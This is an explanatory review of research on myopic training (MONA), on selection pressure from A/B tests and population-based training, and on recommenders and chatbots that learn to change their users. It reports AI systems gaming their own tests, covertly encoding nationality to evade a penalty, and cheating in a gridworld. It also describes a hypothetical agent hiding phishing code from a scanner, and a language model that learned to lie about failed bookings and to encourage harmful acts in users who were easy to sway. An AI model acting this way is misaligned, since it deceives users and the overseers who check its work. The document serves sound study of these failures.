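Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the later rewards instead of the approval. To train the model, the researchers let it work through the whole task, split the record into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply the usual update.

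They prove that this removes what they call a control incentive over later states and rewards, meaning that the agent could not score higher by controlling them. Under MONA, the agent still has a control incentive over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. For example, a model that writes tests gains nothing by making its later coding score easy to earn, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the tests.

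Two further proofs support the view that one-step training can be far-sighted. If the approval equals the value function of the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal over the whole task. If it equals an expert policy's value function, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

In the programming experiment, the researchers ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it would otherwise have had little left to learn. After about 500 updates, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. This model scored well on its own tests and badly on a separate, high-quality set. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests and higher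 on the separate ones.

In the loan experiment, a model that ignored nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.4, by being right 70% of the time. The model trained with MONA reached roughly that level, while the model given ordinary training exceeded it by covertly encoding nationality in the summaries. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and ordinary training still led to covert encoding. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality openly.

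The camera experiment used a four-by-four grid. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the results the researchers released, ordinary training with a neural network ended with a cheating rate of 91.5%. With MONA, the rate was zero, and the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also trained the cheating out of an agent that initially cheated every time. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer optimization horizon to do the task, but even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without cheating.

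One drawback of MONA is that the overseer has to foresee why an action will help, whereas someone who rewards outcomes only has to recognize a good result. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, for example, the program's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have disapproved, so MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move.

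The method also doesn't prevent bad actions that earn a high reward in a single step. A chatbot can flatter a user in one reply, and a programming model can write code that returns the answers its tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise choosing steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Even then, an agent could stumble on a multi-step trick, though training won't reward it for setting one up.

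### Does anyone understand the score?

Later events can't change the reward from either a fixed predictor that takes only the transcript as input or an overseer who approves each reply in advance. The two differ in why an action scores well. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Where results enter |
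|---|---|
| Forecasts how the overseer would finish the task after this action | Nowhere |
| Forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Nowhere |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Nowhere, but the overseer may not understand the forecast |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and scores the result | Through the overseer's actions |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator and scores the result | Through the agent's simulated actions |
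| Has the agent finish the task for real and scores the result | Through the agent's real actions, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases. A surrogate trained on real outcomes is closest to the third method. They illustrate that method's risk with a prediction market on the loan decisions, where traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good. Similarly, a model fitted to return visits might give high scores to sign-offs that make users feel guilty about leaving, because such sign-offs came before return visits in the old data. This could happen without anyone at the company noticing or endorsing the pattern. Refitting the model to the current policy's results would move it towards the last row of the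 table.

This can happen even with a short window. When a frozen copy of the model made the loan decisions, the reward depended only on the summary and the known correct answer, so nothing that happened later could affect it. The model still learned to signal nationality.

An overseer's judgement can block a trick that the overseer hasn't thought of. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that has started sending phishing emails to earn money, and a scanner that catches the malicious code in them. Ordinary reinforcement learning could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compression would earn no extra approval, because the overseer wouldn't see why it helped.

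Human approval of every step is expensive, so developers will want to train models to supply it. Heath tried this in the camera experiment. The approval was one classifier's estimate of the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, minus another's estimate of the probability that it belonged to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. He also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. The cheating classifier needs examples already labelled as cheating, which a company that trains a model to predict return visits usually doesn't have.

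## Can selection reward long-term effects that the training algorithm ignores?

MONA keeps later events out of the training updates. But a company could train several chatbots with MONA and then release whichever one brought back the most users, so selection would still reward a long-term effect that the training ignored.

Krueger and colleagues appear to have been the first to study how such a choice can undo myopic training. They start with auto-induced distributional shift, their term for a change in a learner's incoming data caused by its own behaviour. Some of these shifts are welcome, such as the drop in collisions that a system for warning drivers should produce if it works. Others amount to cheating, as when the click-predicting recommender improves its accuracy by driving people away.

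An incentive for a behaviour is "present" if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is "revealed" if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden", as is a myopic recommender's incentive to drive people away. Krueger and colleagues suspected that a small change to the training method could reveal a hidden incentive even if the measure of performance stayed the same. Because a learner can fail to pursue a revealed incentive through bad luck or lack of data, they built tests simple enough to make such failures unlikely.

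### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

In the main test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one, which it can't observe.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step but lowers the reward on the next step by one point. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, compared with −1/2 for one that always defects. With γ = 0 the agent should learn to defect, and the researchers count this as passing the test. Cooperation is harmless in the game, but it has the same structure as any behaviour that gives up reward now to change what comes later.

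Agents trained with a plain policy-gradient method almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. Every T steps, an outer loop compares the agents' latest rewards, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes the learning rates. The rewards were the same and γ was still 0, but agents in large populations now often cooperated. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and a smaller T gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

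In a second test, which used ordinary prediction, the learner had to guess two random numbers, and the best guess for each was zero. If it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero on the next step and so easier to predict. Plain training led to the best guesses, but learners in large populations with an outer loop often made the bad guess that made the next step easier.

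### Why a discount factor of zero was not enough

One explanation is that the outer loop judges behaviour over a longer period than the learner does. If an agent cooperates with probability p on two successive steps, its average reward on the second is

p − p/2 − 1/2 = −(1 − p)/2

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated on the previous step, and the second is the cost of cooperating now. The agent's own updates respond only to the cost, so they push p down. The outer loop compares agents' full rewards, which rise with p, so it tends to copy the more cooperative agents. To check this explanation, the researchers tried a different outer loop that maximized the sum of the last T rewards. Cooperation appeared again, but only when T was greater than 1.

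Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even at T = 1, when the outer loop evaluates agents on a single step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward is likely to include the benefit. In their example, five agents always cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over a second agent. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns only −1/2. One step later, earlier defections bring both defectors' rewards below the cooperators', and the outer loop starts to replace them.

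The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. With γ = 0, Q-learning averages the rewards each action has earned and usually picks the action with the higher average. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the average would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But the agent tends to repeat its last action, so most defections follow defections and most cooperation follows cooperation, which can bring the two averages close together. In Carlsmith's game, yesterday's gift cancelled out of the update because today's choice didn't depend on yesterday's, but here it does.

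In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time, and some agents still did so in longer runs of 50,000 steps. But the researchers had to give the agent one invented memory of defecting twice in a row and start it as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, every agent learned to defect. The result therefore shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee myopia, but it is not evidence that the failure is common.

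### The news site and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then visit more or less often, depending on how much they like the top article, and they always become slightly more interested in its topic. The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict the next click.

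The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The faster change could be a side effect of faster learning, so the researchers compared learners at equal accuracy. The outer loop was associated with larger shifts above 60% accuracy and smaller ones below it.

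The simulation can't show how easily real audiences change, because the researchers built these effects into it. The results also depended on starting with a nearly even mix of users and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive and raises that rival's score. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy in time to benefit from its own earlier choice. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also kept any of the Q-learning agents from cooperating most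 of the time.

Swapping failed on the simulated news site. When the researchers combined it with the outer loop, the audience and its interests shifted about as fast and as far as before. Without the outer loop, swapping mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the site develop different audiences. A recommender that suits one copy may then do badly in the next.

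### When an A/B test decides the release

A company that chooses between chatbots by testing them on users runs a similar outer loop. Suppose the company with the cover-letter chatbot trains it on satisfaction alone. With the same KL penalty as before, the chatbot gives reply B, the draft with an offer to finish tomorrow, 27% of the time.

Suppose a second training run happens to produce a version that gives reply B 37% of the time. Its users are slightly less satisfied (86.3% compared with 87.3%), but more return within seven days (about 45.6% compared with 44.1%). With 10,000 users in each group, the difference in returns is about twice its standard error, so a seven-day test would detect it slightly more often than not. If the company releases the version with more returns, its users will get reply B more often than the training reward alone would favour.

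If the company starts the next round of training from the winner and uses the same reward and penalty, reply B falls from 37% to 18%. Selection therefore works more easily on traits that the training reward neither encourages nor discourages, such as a friendly sign-off that raters don't care about. In the prisoner's dilemma, training worked against the outer loop, which prevailed only with large populations and frequent selection. A company usually compares far fewer models, and Sigerson and colleagues report that typical experiments on online platforms last three days to three months.

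An A/B test also has a limited horizon, because it credits a version only with what happens during the test. Suppose January's release makes people loyal for years. When the company starts another test in March, it divides these loyal users at random between the new candidates, so their loyalty raises every candidate's score equally. Reassigning users between tests has much the same effect as context swapping. Within a week-long test, though, each user normally stays with one version, so that version gets credit if something it did early in the week brings the user back later. If the company trains its next model from the winner, that week plausibly falls within Carlsmith's incentivized episode. A company that judged releases by comparing this year's retention with last year's could reward effects that last much longer.

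Some companies already choose language models partly by retention. Photoroom's *Our Setup for A/B Testing LLMs with Millions of Users* describes how the photo-editing company compares models on how often users export an image, how long this takes, whether they pay, how they rate the results and whether they come back to export again.

### Evolution, or a reward of 0 or 1

In late 2025, one critic argued that A/B testing implicitly optimizes chatbots for user retention. If updates were random mutations and only those that raised retention survived, the process would be a form of evolution. According to *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), families of models evolve in this sense when new models inherit much of their structure from earlier ones and success in deployment makes developers more likely to copy a model or build on it.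 *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares gradient descent to the development of one organism, and choices by developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine whether it survives and reproduces.

The critic also compared A/B testing to basic reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1. In that setup, only replies that earn 1 change the model, much as a company might release an update only if retention rises.

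But A/B testing differs from reinforcement learning in where the updates come from. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded reply itself more likely. In an A/B test, developers can only keep or reject a change that someone has already made for another reason, perhaps to fix a bug or improve the model's answers about medicine.

### How strong is the pressure?

The critic conceded that the selection pressure is weak, at one bit per proposed update, and doubted that it had played a major role in shaping models so far. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. If each experiment ended in a yes or no, that would give at most about 10,000 to 100,000 bits a year.

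The real figure is lower because most answers are no. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) compiled published success rates, the highest of which was 33%. GrowthBook, which sells A/B testing software, puts the median success rate at about 10%. At that rate, the answer is so predictable that it carries only about 0.47 bits.

Some experiment results are also wrong. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the formula that Kohavi and colleagues use implies that 22% of apparent successes are false. After accounting for both false positives and missed improvements, each experiment provides about 0.25 bits of information on whether a change helps, or roughly 2,500 to 25,000 bits a year for the whole platform. A single training run that scored a million conversations as 0 or 1 could provide up to a million bits.

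Many of a platform's experiments also have nothing to do with an AI model. The critic counted five announced updates to ChatGPT and 92 changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in October 2025. If the companies had tested each one for its effect on retention and kept up that pace for a year, the results would have provided about 15 bits for ChatGPT and 280 for Claude Code.

That is too little information to specify a complicated personality, but it could be enough to change one simple trait a lot. Suppose a company tests 100 updates a year and releases the ten with the best retention scores. Each update also unintentionally changes how often the chatbot invites people to come back, and these changes have standard deviation σ. If the changes and the scores are normally distributed with correlation r, the ten releases together shift the trait by about 17.5rσ on average.

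At r = 0.1, the shift is about 1.8σ, less than the roughly 3σ that ten random changes would typically add up to in either direction. At r = 0.5, it is almost 9σ. The critic's concession therefore seems right for traits that barely affect retention in a test, but a trait with a strong effect could change a lot within a year if the changes accumulate and later training doesn't reverse them.

This estimate treats updates as random, but developers learn from each result. They see how large an effect was, often on several metrics, and can propose more changes like the ones that worked. The team that started sending a notification every seven days didn't have to come up with the idea by accident. One update can also change a model's behaviour a lot, as the GPT-4o release of April 2025 did.

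Other factors in the decision to release a model could weaken or reverse the pressure towards retention. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that developers also use evaluations and their own impressions to decide whether to deploy a model, and that this selection often works against what the training reward encourages. Ideally it removes bad traits, but it can also favour a model that hides them well.

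The estimate also leaves out users who switch between companies. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates this kind of selection by letting users copy peers who report better results, both in which model they choose and in the general attitude they give it. The simulation identifies which combinations of model and attitude would spread, but doesn't predict how quickly.

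### Outer loops for language models

Population-based training has been rare for language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied it to groups of eight models. A model whose validation score fell far enough behind the group's best received the weights of a stronger model. A model that was only somewhat behind kept its weights but received altered training settings. On four benchmarks of reasoning and tool use, the groups did better on average than eight independent models with the same computing budget.

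The validation tasks were fixed, so a model's earlier answers could not make later tasks easier. The incentive Krueger and colleagues studied was therefore absent. It could appear if a developer used the same outer loop but gave each model its own group of users and scored it by how many it retained.

In *Selection Is Not Learning*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) study a process closer to a release decision. Their language models train on tasks they generate themselves, and after each round the researchers either keep the updated model or go back to the previous one. The researchers test each update on fresh questions because a model chosen for its high score may have scored well partly by luck. Fresh questions help correct the inflated score, but they would not remove an incentive to influence users if the company still judged each update by return visits.

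None of these experiments repeats the prisoner's dilemma test on a language model. The test evaluates learning algorithms, so it doesn't transfer easily to a finished model. A researcher could explain the game's goal in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording. Fine-tuning the model on the game with γ = 0 would be more direct, although a model that cooperated might only be imitating far-sighted people in its original training data. Comparing fine-tuning with and without an outer loop would help, because both groups would start with the same tendency to imitate.

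## Do systems rewarded for users' later behaviour learn to change the users?

On Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, readers' interests shifted even though the recommender learned only to predict the next click. A reward for later behaviour gives a system a more direct incentive to change people. A chatbot trained on seven-day returns is rewarded for any change in its users that brings them back. One reply to the cover-letter request might explain enough for the user to write the next letter alone, while another might leave the user convinced that they can't write one without help. If the second reply brings more people back, training favours it.

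Recommenders have a similar incentive. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because more content matches them or because people with strong tastes engage more. A system rewarded for later engagement can earn more reward by moving people towards those tastes. If some recommendations happen to shift people in a direction that raises later engagement, and the effect is large enough to stand out from the noise, training will make those recommendations more common, even if the system has no theory of psychology.

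### Simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose tastes they represented as angles on a circle. Users chose from lists of items, usually picking something close to their current taste. Their tastes then drifted towards what they expected to enjoy in future, based on what the system had been showing them, but they were reluctant to give up what they already liked. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable in some parts of the circle, which made users there easier to engage.

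Researchers compared a myopic recommender, which maximized engagement with the next item, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a longer sequence. They scored the items users chose by how much those items appealed to the users at the time, how much they would have appealed to the same users at the start, and how much they would have appealed if the users had been seeing random recommendations instead. They used the drift in tastes under random recommendations as a rough proxy for natural change.

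| Recommender | Appeal to current tastes | Appeal to initial tastes | Appeal to tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but it led people to choose items that, overall, would not have appealed to them at the start. The myopic recommender moved people in the same direction, but less far.

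The penalty added the other two scores to the reward, with equal weight. It kept users much closer to their initial tastes but cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, to slightly below that of the ordinary myopic system. A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained the penalized system on a model of users learned from recorded choices. The results were almost as good.

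Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions to increase later engagement. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make through the same training if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

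In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender chose 30 posts for each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There were five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarize people.

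The recommender, trained with Q-learning, learned a three-phase strategy. It first identified whether a user was left-wing or right-wing, then recommended mostly posts from the opposing side, and in the second half of the sequence recommended posts from the user's own side. It gave centrists, whom it couldn't polarize, what they already liked. It used the same strategy on partisan users it had not been trained on.

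A longer sequence gives the recommender more posts over which to recover lost clicks. It loses about 2.4 clicks by showing the strong-left user eight right-wing posts. With 22 posts still to come, it recovers them if the user's click rate on left-wing posts rises from 40% to more than 51%. If the sequence ended after 12 posts, only four would remain, and the rate would have to reach 100%, which the simulation doesn't allow.

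However, a crude alternative that experimented for ten posts and then stuck with the user's favourite source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly arrived at the manipulative strategy when a harmless one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a company could give up tampering with little loss of reward, at least in this simulation.

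A longer horizon can make new kinds of influence possible and rewarding, but it can also discourage harmful influence by counting its later effects. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw them. Showing him the first one gives the system a reward of −100 and each later one gives it 100, so turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist yields a positive total reward from the third step. Clickbait, by contrast, gets a click now but erodes trust, so a system with a longer horizon will avoid it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

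### Can recommenders move real users?

The main objection to these simulations is that their designers built them so that the system could change the users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarization greatly simplified. The simulations show that standard training methods can find a way to increase reward by changing users, if one exists. Field studies are needed to determine whether one exists on real platforms.

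The newest studies mainly concern what people see and do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment with a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Users behaved differently during the campaign, the recommender learned from this, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. The paper suggests that such campaigns can uncover latent preferences, so the lasting change may have been in the recommender's model of its users more than in the users.

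*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares the algorithmic and chronological feeds on X. The algorithm amplified right-leaning content by 22% for left-leaning users and reduced left-leaning content by 17% for right-leaning users. This kind of audit measures exposure, so it can't detect changes in anyone's views.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, measured how changes to feed ranking affected users' attitudes. They used a browser extension to test five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election, with 9,386 participants including a control group. The new rankings favoured content such as constructive posts and reliable news. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party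 by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, but had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other side. The extension didn't work on mobile apps, so the effect of changing a whole platform could be larger.

The strongest evidence that an existing algorithm changes opinions comes from a seven-week experiment on X in 2023. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions on policies and current news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Among people who already used the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect. Neither change affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

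The researchers found a likely reason for this asymmetry. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the same accounts. But users who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the study didn't measure.

This could help explain why experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on polarization when they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) had already raised this possibility. Over many years, recommendations may have shaped whom people follow, and temporarily changing the feed doesn't undo that.

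The main evidence against large changes in preferences comes from India. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a short-video platform that replaced personalized recommendations with random posts for two million users, while six million others kept the usual algorithm. Over a month, users in the random group spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer posts that Kalra classed as toxic (political posts abusing India's Muslim minority). But they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and those who had previously seen the most toxic posts sought out content the feed no longer showed them. A later survey found no detectable difference between the two groups' political attitudes, and was precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points.

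Kalra's experiment is close to a real-world version of the random baseline that Carroll and colleagues simulated. It gives little sign that people's tastes quickly drift back once the algorithm stops steering them. That could mean the algorithm never changed their tastes much, or that the changes last more than a month.

Liu, Hu and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), giving people more partisan recommendations on a site designed to look like YouTube. They found limited effects on political attitudes in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of months of use.

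Real users therefore seem much harder to move than simulated ones, at least in their politics. The experiments can't show whether recommenders learn to change people because doing so increases their reward. X's algorithm increased engagement and shifted opinions, but the posts it promoted were already more popular, so the shift in opinion may not have contributed to the increase in engagement. To test for user tampering, a company could train one recommender on immediate clicks and another on return visits, assign users to them at random for several months, and then show everyone the same feed for a final period. If the two groups chose different things during that period, the recommenders would have changed users' habits or tastes in different ways. Google used a similar final period to find out whether seeing poor adverts had led people to ignore adverts.

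A small average effect can also include large changes in a few people. If an algorithm moved 2% of its users by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would shift by 0.02 standard deviations, which is less than the effect Stray and colleagues found.

### A language model that targets a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this kind of targeting in a language model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round they collected conversations and trained the model to produce more like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

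| Setting | What users tended to reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a ticket or table | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | Play down the dangers |
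| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse the user's opinion, however extreme |

Before training, the model almost never behaved harmfully, except occasionally when giving advice about risky actions. Within a few rounds of training, harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings, and it grew more extreme. In one conversation, the trained model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that taking a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea.

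At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. So they made only some users "gameable", meaning the model could win their approval by harmful means, and gave the model notes on each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. For example, two versions of a user called Mateo sent identical messages about losing his temper at work and at home. The model urged the independent Mateo to explore the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his staff and family were to blame.

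In further tests where half the users were gameable, the model could also learn to identify them from arbitrary traits, small differences in their first message or their next reply, though less reliably in some cases.

The researchers tried two main remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, which was harder for the filter to recognize as manipulation. For example, when one user mentioned a slight worry about subtitles at a film festival, the model replied with how tiring subtitles could be.

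Standard tests often missed the problem. On one sycophancy benchmark, where a higher score is worse, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after learning to target the 2% of users who were gameable. Adding safety examples to the therapy training lowered the score to 0.06, although the model's behaviour with gameable users hardly improved. A general benchmark is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

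As with the recommenders, the simulated users in this experiment rewarded what they were programmed to reward. But for the result to hold with real users, only a small minority of them need to give ratings like these, which is a weaker assumption than most people having tastes that are easy to change.

All the feedback in this study came during a conversation or at its end, so the study shows that training on users' reactions can teach a model to influence users, but not that a delayed reward lengthens the model's horizon. Even in the advice setting, where a transplant patient skips a dose of essential medicine and reports feeling wonderful, the report comes later in the same conversation.

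Asking for ratings later might have prevented some of this behaviour. A user who arrives at a restaurant to find no reservation will probably not give the chatbot a good rating the next day. A later rating would help less if the chatbot had changed the user's idea of what was good for them, because that change would also affect the rating.

### Which changes are legitimate?

Carroll and colleagues take up this problem in their 2024 paper. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each action a with a single reward function, R(s, a, s′), where s is the situation before the action and s′ is the situation after it. The paper replaces this function with a family of functions, R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ stands for everything in a person's mind that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so we have to choose which θ to use when scoring each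 action before we can say which policy is best.

The two possible judges in Bob's case are Bob as he is now, who wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories even if he later comes to like them, and Bob the conspiracy theorist, who would want it always to show them. The intuition that the present Bob should decide depends on the story. If the system instead offered piano lessons that Bob dreads at first and later loves, many people would side with the later Bob, even though the rewards could be exactly the same. A rule based only on the rewards and how they change can't distinguish the two cases.

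Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system gains by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| The user's at the end | The user's earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | The system resists legitimate changes of mind |
| The user's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help people develop better preferences than they would have had anyway |
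| The user's at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how it develops | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
| The user's now, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays |
| That of one "correct" version of the user | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
| That of every version the user could become, each compared with having no system | Doing nothing may be the only option that all of them accept |

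Two of these rules resemble common uses of delayed outcomes. Rewarding return visits relies on the user's judgement at each moment, since each visit depends on what the user wants at that time. A satisfaction survey sent weeks later is closer to relying on the user's judgement at the end. It can detect regret, but it can also record approval from a user whose standards the system has changed.

Optimizing for the user's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that if someone became interested in politics on their own, a recommender tied to an old model of their tastes would keep withholding political content. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the system will leave people's preferences alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his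 original ambition should encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he becomes.

The penalty in the 2022 simulation depends partly on how people would have developed without the system, which is approximated using random recommendations. It discourages any large departure from that path, whether the system is drawing someone into conspiracy theories or helping them overcome a phobia. For a tutor or a therapy chatbot, changing the user may be the whole purpose.

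Carroll and colleagues' own proposed rule allows a system to influence a user only if no version of that user would rather have had no system at all. In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. They suggest that when such a cautious rule leaves a system with nothing to do, designers should ask whether to build the system. They also observe that people help one another in acceptable ways without a settled theory of whose preferences count, and they hope that AI systems can learn to make similar compromises.

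## Where are chatbots trained or chosen for bringing users back?

Kaon, which makes entertainment apps, is the clearest public case of a company including return visits in a chatbot's training reward. At Chai, Meta and OpenAI, return visits influenced the product in other ways.

| Company | Signals in the reward, and when they arrive | Role of return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Chai | Further messages and requests for a new reply, within minutes | A 30-day comparison of finished systems |
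| Meta | Heart reactions, usually within seconds | A reason for choosing hearts as the reward |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among others | One of the results that favoured a version in live tests |
| Kaon | Reading time, further messages and return visits, from seconds to at least a day | Part of the reward |

### Chai's filter

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it dull. They then had the chatbot write four possible replies to each message. A much smaller model scored the replies, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

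The filter used these scores to pick the best of four replies, but the scores never changed the language model's weights. Users still saw high-scoring replies more often, much as they would have after a round of training.

The filter learned from whether the user kept writing in the conversation and whether they pressed a button to get a different reply. In one experiment, the team trained three filters on these signals and gave each to a separate group of new users for 30 days. The gains below are relative to the same chatbot without a filter.

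| What the filter predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three filters, the one that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. A company that chose among them by conversation length would have picked that one and missed more than half of the available gain in retention. Chai ran the same risk by using conversation length to decide which candidates got a month-long test. The filter based on requests for a new reply might never have reached that test.

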